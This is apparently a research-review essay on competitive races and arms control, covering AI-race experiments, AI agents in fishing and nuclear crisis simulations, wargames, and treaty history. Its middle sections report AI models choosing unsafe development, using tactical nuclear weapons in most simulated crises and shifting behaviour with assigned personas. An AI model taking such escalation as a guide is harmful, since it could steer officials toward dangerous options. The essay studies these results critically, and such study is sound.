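The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But when both had just chosen Unsafe, the player in front was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who favour Unsafe development get ahead by using it, so the leader is often the bigger risk-taker, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Giving a randomly chosen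 player a head start would be a better test.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how much less risk people would take without one. A setback hit only the company that took the risk, so the experiment also left out the shared disaster at the centre of most models of AI races. The players had no way to talk or make an agreement.

### The same race with AI models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play this game, each against copies of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were also more cautious than people, at 22 and 33 per cent.

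The models also responded to risk in different ways. The next table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices for people and five of the models. The last row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of the game, which they built from four simple strategies.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
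| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |

Neither people nor these five models showed the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts. The evolutionary model comes close to the human results only with a lot of random behaviour added. Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Based on the payoffs above, this is also roughly the strategy that gives two copies of Claude Opus 5 the highest combined payoff.

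GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human one, but individual people varied far more than runs of most of the models. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the people. Every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, both of which began with a Safe move on each side, and 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's runs fell into three. Some of this contrast comes from the comparison itself, because sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. Together, the seven models covered a wide range.

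When Pham and colleagues told AI models that the company's executive was a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played. An AI model's behaviour in such a race may therefore depend mostly on the persona its user gives it.

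Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. In Han's earlier theory, larger groups are more dangerous partly because they are more likely to include someone who skimps on safety. These races can't test that idea because all the players in a group were copies of the same model.

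It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They didn't give the full quiz to the seven models in the main comparison, which may well have done better.

### AI models as fishers and heads of state

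Researchers have put AI models into other collective action problems. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, several AI agents fish the same lake for up to twelve rounds and can talk between catches. *Theory of Scene* (2026) explains that the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, that whatever remains after each round's catch doubles up to that limit, and that the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each every round without depleting the lake. If each takes 11, the stock before each catch falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake. Each agent ends up with 39 units instead of the 120 it could have caught over twelve rounds.

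Only a small fraction of the models in the original tests kept the lake's fish from dying out. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the others failed because they could not reason about the long-term effects of their catch. In Hardin's tragedy, by contrast, each herder understands the damage and adds an animal anyway. These failures are therefore little evidence of whether people who can foresee a collapse will cooperate to prevent it.

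In a newer version of the simulation, agents can propose and vote on rules, which the software then puts into effect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), this raised the chance that all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five. The first result fits Ostrom's view that people who live under rules should help make them, but her villagers also had to catch and fine offenders themselves.

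*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

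Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to surrender, but none did. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in every such game but in only 17 per cent of open-ended ones. This recalls the danger of a race that is about to end. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, which may explain part of the difference.

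The same model can look far more restrained in another test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of answers but chose to use it in less than 2 per cent. Payne's games gave the models many more chances to use a nuclear weapon, averaging about 16 turns, but a 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 27 per cent of games. The rest of the gap is probably due to the setting, since Payne's models were trying to win a long contest and a nuclear strike could win it.

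Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a state should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 declined 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69 per cent, while GPT-5.2 chose cooperation in 56 per cent of its answers. The yes-or-no format may partly explain these refusals. When the team repeated some of the arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A yes-or-no question can therefore make a party in an assurance game look as if it would defect whatever the others did.

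These tests are weak evidence about what governments would do. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. That gap may reflect real differences in policy or just what people have written about those countries. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that, in another game, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Unlike the models, real leaders must answer to generals, allies and voters, and might die in a war they start.

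Few studies directly compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues did not test their scenarios on human experts, though they cite an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security specialists. The results are therefore more useful as a warning to officials who consult such models than as evidence about how people behave. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a model that readily suggests nuclear threats could still influence the options given to a leader.

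### Role-playing exercises with experts

Exercises with human players avoid some of these problems. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, participants play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all competing to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

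Technology companies in the game generally raced one another, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Companies usually sided with their own country, which produced an American bloc and a Chinese one. Teams often spied on one another and stole AI models or research secrets. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often deceived one another.

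In the game, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left power divided, whereas some models assume that the winner takes everything. Races between blocs could still end in violence, because the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. The game's facilitators grew more worried about such a war over the years. They also came to think that a successful agreement would have to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Like Tan's proposal to share the prize, this guarantee would make coming second less frightening.

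These lessons come from the memories of the three lead facilitators, collected by an independent interviewer in structured interviews. People tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The designers also built the game around a race and meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the players' racing is unsurprising. Their difficulty in keeping agreements is more informative, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it came from the players, the rules or how the facilitators ran the game.

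RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as senior officials responding to a crisis. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total in the hundreds. Some of the scenarios concern disasters more than races. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

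Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the most relevant scenario six times, as described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Participants advise the American president after intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Later, a leading American company announces that it has already passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

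Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. In the 1949 dispute over the hydrogen bomb, advisers similarly disagreed about how much a country would suffer by coming second.

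Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a decisive lead would last. But the exercise can't show that better information would change anyone's advice, because people who already favour confrontation may be readier to believe in such a lead. All the participants advised the same government, so the exercise didn't test how China would respond to an offer to slow down. RAND could test the effect of information by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that any lead would be short-lived, and could add a second team to play China and respond to offers.

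## Arms control between rivals

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though limits should appeal to both sides. Two countries that build a thousand missiles each may be no safer than if they had built a hundred each, and they have spent far more. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is fear of secret cheating, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a government can remove this fear by letting the other side inspect its weapons. That leaves the question of why governments so often refuse inspections.

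Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to arms control because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it and what other weapons it holds. As a country reveals more to prove its compliance, its rival may gain more by breaking the agreement.

### When no amount of openness is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, country A worries that country B will arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or turns to an arms race or a war. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to spend money on developing new weapons, which may take several attempts. Once B has the weapons, A has to offer it more. Under an arms control deal, A gives B a better share as long as B doesn't arm, and withdraws that share if it catches B trying to arm.

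A simplified example with a single decision illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 100. In an arms race, A gets 50, B gets 30, and they waste the other 20. If B arms secretly under a deal and succeeds, it can demand 80. If A catches B first, an arms race follows and B gets 30.

With only satellites and spies, A has a 40 per cent chance of catching B cheating. B gets 30 if it is caught and 80 if it is not, so cheating is worth an average of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80, or 60. B will therefore keep a deal only if it gets at least 60, and A wants at least the 50 it could get from an arms race. No deal can meet both demands, because they add up to 110 and there is only 100 to share.

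Inspections make cheating less attractive, so B will settle for less, but A will want more because what its inspectors learn would help it in an arms race or a war. In the table, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection improves A's prospects by 2 if B has few secrets near the inspected sites and by 7 if B has many.

| Chance of catching B | Least B will accept | Least A will accept, few secrets | Total | Least A will accept, many secrets | Total |
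|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no inspections) | 60 | 50 | 110 | 50 | 110 |
| 60% | 50 | 54 | 104 | 64 | 114 |
| 80% | 40 | 58 | 98 | 78 | 118 |
| 100% | 30 | 62 | 92 | 92 | 122 |

A deal is possible only where the total is 100 or less. If B has few secrets, a deal becomes possible once the chance of detection reaches about 73 per cent. If B has many secrets, every added inspection makes agreement harder, and no level of openness satisfies both sides.

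If inspections revealed no secrets, A would still accept 50, and with perfect detection the total would be 80, however much B could gain from undetected cheating. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the temptation to cheat can't prevent a deal by itself, because if A sees immediately that B is arming, it can respond as it would have without an agreement. This may be too optimistic when A has also disarmed, since a country that has closed its missile factories needs time to reopen them.

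Countries can also do without inspections if cheating would gain them little. If succeeding in secret were worth only 60 to B, cheating would be worth 48 at the original 40 per cent chance of detection, and the two countries could agree. An agreement that leaves a country with a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than one that leaves it with none, because a few hidden bombs matter much more in the second case.

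### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The main naval powers limited the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They discussed limits on armies and air forces too, but never agreed on any.

The naval treaties needed no inspections because large warships were easy to watch. The ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new battleship. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but that would hardly matter.

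Armies and air forces were much harder to check from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the system worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement, but Britain refused because inspectors would discover that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and France might stop believing the promise if it knew how low the stocks were. American officials similarly worried about showing Japan their defences in the Philippines.

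Jervis's work on the security dilemma suggests another explanation, which is that governments limited the weapons they considered offensive. Coe and Vaynman looked for this in the conference records and found little support. Delegates never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

The naval limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though countries kept arming in other ways. They ended after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Japan then built, behind screens, the Yamato, the largest battleship ever launched, and the Allies did not learn the true size of its guns until after the Second World War. Governments could count a rival's battleships more easily than they could measure them, at least when the rival tried hard to hide the details.

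### Iraq and the inspectors

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure the country gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

American intelligence could not have settled the question alone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and it still had the scientists to rebuild both. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington, but the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed the weapons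 programmes and guarded Saddam, so interviewing its staff about weapons could also have revealed how to kill him. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman show that most of the obstruction involved this office and Saddam's palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a country is complying, but the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

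Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The last months before the invasion make this doubtful. From late 2002, Iraq let inspectors into its palaces under a new United Nations resolution. They found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded anyway. The United States had also said in the 1990s that proof of disarmament would not be enough to end sanctions, so Iraq had little to gain by providing it. The trade-off explains Iraq's behaviour better than it explains the American decision to go to war.

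### The Baruch Plan and the partial test ban

The first proposal to control nuclear weapons went further than any treaty since. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and could inspect any country. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before any controls were set up. At the end of the year the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

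Inspectors travelling freely through the Soviet Union would have found military targets and seen how badly the war had weakened the country. Even if inspections had carried no such risks, the two sides would still have had to agree on who gave up what first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs during the transition and still know how to make them afterwards, while the Soviet Union gave up the chance to build its own. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, so he might have refused any plan that preserved the American lead.

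The CIA observed in a 1951 report that thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, so its earlier refusals weren't a matter of principle.

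A ban on nuclear tests ran into the same problem. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted a number of inspections each year. The Soviet Union offered fewer, arguing that compulsory visits would amount to spying. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. The ban responded to public fears about radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the growth of arsenals, as Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*.

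### A race against missiles that did not exist

Emery-Xu and colleagues use American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s as their example of a race driven by a mistaken estimate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. From an accurate count, the Americans would have learned that a first strike on a handful of sites could destroy almost every Soviet missile able to reach the United States. Soviet secrecy protected a weakness, much as British secrecy had between the wars. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, a country without a deal stays closed even though its rival already knows that it is arming, because openness would weaken its position in a conflict.

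Satellites let the United States estimate the size of the Soviet missile force without Soviet cooperation. They returned their first photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts credited the Soviet Union with only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The United States now knew it was ahead, which removed one motive for the arms race, but both countries had others. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness in long-range ones.

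### What satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with inspections on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials also privately disliked the inspections, because inspectors might learn details of American warheads. In 1972 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I), which limited missile launchers and required no inspections. The negotiators limited silos and submarines because satellites could count them but not the missiles themselves.

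Coe and Vaynman credit improvements in satellites for this success. But the Soviet Union also had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers and had started to put its military missiles in underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from its space rockets. A comparison of two negotiations can't show which of these changes mattered most.

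The agreements of the 1970s limited weapons that satellites could see. As Woolf notes, they did not limit the number of warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union both put several on each missile.

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In talks in the early 1980s, according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States asked for inspections at any time and in any place, then decided that it could not accept them at its own plants. Negotiators later found a way to make inspections reveal less. The Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the similar-looking SS-25, which it would allow. American experts devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's design. In the table above, this moved the two countries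 from many secrets to few. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 then eliminated the whole class of land-based intermediate-range missiles.

Soviet politics also changed between the two rounds. The new leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev concluded that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but not dangerous. The severity of the trade-off therefore depended partly on who judged it. The last INF inspections took place in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

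### Technologies that look civilian and are everywhere

Almost all weapons technology has civilian uses, but some of it is much harder to control than the rest. Political scientists have traced part of the difference to two features of the technology. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. If it is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will also see many other secrets.

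The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and satellite images can't show which it is doing. But nuclear plants are few and usually stand apart from other facilities, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Many governments have accepted close inspections of their nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspecting a warship could reveal more about a country's other military capabilities, because navies use warships for many purposes. But a battleship does not look like a cargo ship, so countries could limit warships without going aboard.

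Weapons that attack satellites have been hard to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1970s both superpowers also relied on satellites for many military tasks, so inspections could expose secrets. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban and that closer checks might reveal sensitive information.

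Countries have agreed almost no limits on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. The main exception is the ban on biological weapons, which has no system of inspections. This pattern suggests that the two features hinder agreement, but widely used technologies are also more valuable, so governments may simply be less willing to give them up. AI is likely to have both features, since similar software can serve a hospital or an army. Countries may find it easier to agree on rules about visible conduct, such as a ban on a certain kind of attack, but they would then learn of a breach only after the damage was done.

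### New START and what followed

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, shows how much inspection rivals can accept. Signed in 2010, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and an exchange of data every six months, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

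Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Biden extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the most it allowed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation without withdrawing, blaming Western military support for Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia shrug as landmark nuclear treaty expires* (2026). The limits still mostly held. American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes their "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

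In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but by January he was saying "if it expires, it expires", according to the non-profit NTI. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it "badly negotiated", DW (2026) reported, and asked for a new one.

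American officials wanted the new treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China replied that Russia and the United States should make cuts first (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The US Department of Defense puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads, almost three times its size in 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

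Russia said in February that it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. This resembles the conditional cooperation that can hold in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but each side is now less likely to notice a breach. Counting silos by satellite is easier than counting the warheads on the missiles inside them. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned that Russia could get ahead in a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles.

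By August, Washington was still declining to discuss keeping the limits. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

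On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). They gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In his published remarks, President Xi did not repeat China's demand that the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts before it would negotiate. That morning, however, Trump had told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own.

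### How much the trade-off explains

The end of New START is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's argument that the need for safe monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, two countries make a deal whenever inspections can catch cheating without revealing too much. American and Russian inspections had met that condition for years, yet the limits still lapsed. The trade-off between catching cheating and revealing too much may well obstruct the broader treaty that Washington wants, because Chinese bases and small warheads in storage would be much harder to inspect safely. But it doesn't explain why the United States never took up Russia's offer to keep the old limits for another year.

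Domestic politics is an older explanation for failed agreements. During the Cold War, hawks in Washington often rejected treaties as too weakly verified. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections had been harmless, both governments could have accepted enough of them to satisfy the strictest hawk. This reply works only for critics whose real concern was cheating, not for those who opposed limits regardless of inspections. Critics of either kind could complain about verification in public, so such complaints don't show which kind a critic was.

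Some governments also believe that military superiority is worth having. Coe and Vaynman argue that these governments should still prefer to achieve it by agreement, because that is cheaper than an arms race. But the weaker side would have to accept being permanently behind in return for concessions elsewhere, and trust the stronger side to keep making them. Such a bargain is possible in their model, but real governments may doubt that the concessions would continue.

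Many people think rivals must be roughly equal before they will agree to limits. This fits the Soviet refusal in 1964, the agreements of 1972 and China's position today. Equality can't be a strict requirement, because in 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Japanese officers resented the ratio, though, and Japan left the treaty when it could not get equality.

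Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but they cover only a few rivalries, several of them from the Cold War. The archives are good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off and sometimes refused inspections because of it, but much weaker evidence of how often it was decisive. Many rivals never opened negotiations, so they left no record of which inspections they would have refused. A stronger test would be to find rivals who could have checked each other safely and count how many reached an agreement.

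## Ozone, chemical and biological weapons, and scientists' moratoria

Most of the arms control cases involve two or three rivals. But some treaties have well over a hundred members, and scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to pause research without any treaty. Four questions help to compare these cases: what a party gained by defecting, whether others could detect it, what happened to those who did not join, and whether a substitute existed for what the parties gave up.

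| | Gain from defecting | Could others see it? | Cost of staying outside | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | Small for most rich countries | Yes, from air samples, after a delay | Loss of trade in the banned chemicals | Yes, often from the same companies |
| **Kyoto Protocol (1997)** | Large savings on energy | Mostly | None | Expensive at the time |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Small in most governments' view, but not in Moscow's | Rarely | None | Other weapons |
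| **Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)** | Small for most armies, large for Syria's government | Large stocks yes, small ones no | Loss of trade in some chemicals | Other weapons |
| **Pause on recombinant DNA (1974–75)** | A few months' lead | Yes, on publication | Disapproval from colleagues and funders | Other experiments |
| **Heritable gene editing** | Fame, perhaps profit | Often only after a birth | Prosecution in some countries | Embryo screening in most cases |
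| **Mirror-image bacteria** | Little so far | Probably, in the early stages | Disapproval from colleagues and funders | Mirror-image molecules made chemically |

### Why countries gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to stop using them.

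The United States pushed hard for the treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that it did so because it expected to gain even if nobody else acted. The US Environmental Protection Agency made these estimates at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

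Cutting alone was worth an estimated 65 times its cost to the United States, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have left the country worse off. The estimates don't show what the United States would have gained by letting others cut while it did not, but its own cuts were so cheap that they would probably have been worth making even then. In Olson's terms, the United States was a member of the group with a large enough stake to pay for some of the public good by itself.

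The United States still needed other countries to act. The agency expected 50 per cent of the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Most of the benefit of acting alone would therefore have come from delaying the damage.

The dollar figures depend on a forecast of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. A later estimate put the treaty's benefits to the whole world at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the agency had expected for the United States alone, but it counted benefits only through 2060. Even if the agency had overstated the benefit of acting alone sixtyfold, the cuts would still have paid for themselves.

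Other governments saw the costs differently. Britain exported CFCs and listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a large producer. European negotiators wanted only a freeze, while the Americans proposed a cut of 95 per cent. American consumers had already halved their purchases of spray cans in the 1970s. The US government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and in 1983 it began asking for a worldwide ban on the same uses.

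DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had lobbied against strict controls. It changed its position in 1986, after American companies had made progress on substitutes. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes and stop foreign competitors from taking over the CFC market. Sunstein says the company's motives remain unclear and that it was probably also worried about its reputation. Regulation was partly responsible for the substitutes, since companies had little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheap and legal.

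### Trade limits and money for poorer countries

Trade rules soon gave countries outside the treaty reasons to join. *Article 4*, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990. Its original version provided for a ban on importing listed products that contained CFCs.

Such a rule can turn free riding into an assurance game. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, trade with each of 100 other countries is worth 0.2, and members and non-members can't trade with each other. If nobody else has joined, a country that joins loses 10 from the phase-out and 20 in trade. If everyone else has joined, it loses 10 by joining and 20 by staying out. Leaving aside any benefit to the ozone layer, a country does better by joining once more than 75 of the others have joined.

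Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that members never had to carry out their threat to cut off trade. The threat was credible because cutting off trade would also have helped members, by stopping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any. Experts judged this unworkable because customs officers can't easily tell how a factory made something.

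Poorer countries used few CFCs, and rich countries had caused most of the damage. Skin cancer is also rarer among people with dark skin, so some of these countries had less to gain. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years before they had to cut CFCs, and in 1990 members set up a fund to cover those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. The payments and the trade threat came at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to countries' decisions to join. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) notes that every country eventually joined.

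### Catching illegal CFCs

From 2010 the treaty banned making CFCs for any use that would release them into the air. Researchers then found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, were rising. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the increase at about 30 per cent by the mid-2010s, more than old refrigerators and foam could explain. Air measurements pointed to eastern China, and *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60 per cent of the increase to that region.

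Scientists first reported the problem publicly in 2018, about five years after the emissions began to rise. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level. The delay in reporting did limited damage. According to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, the ozone hole would likely disappear by 2065 without these emissions, and ten years of such production for foam would postpone that by a few years. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year, about five times the increase that researchers had found, would postpone it by well over a decade.

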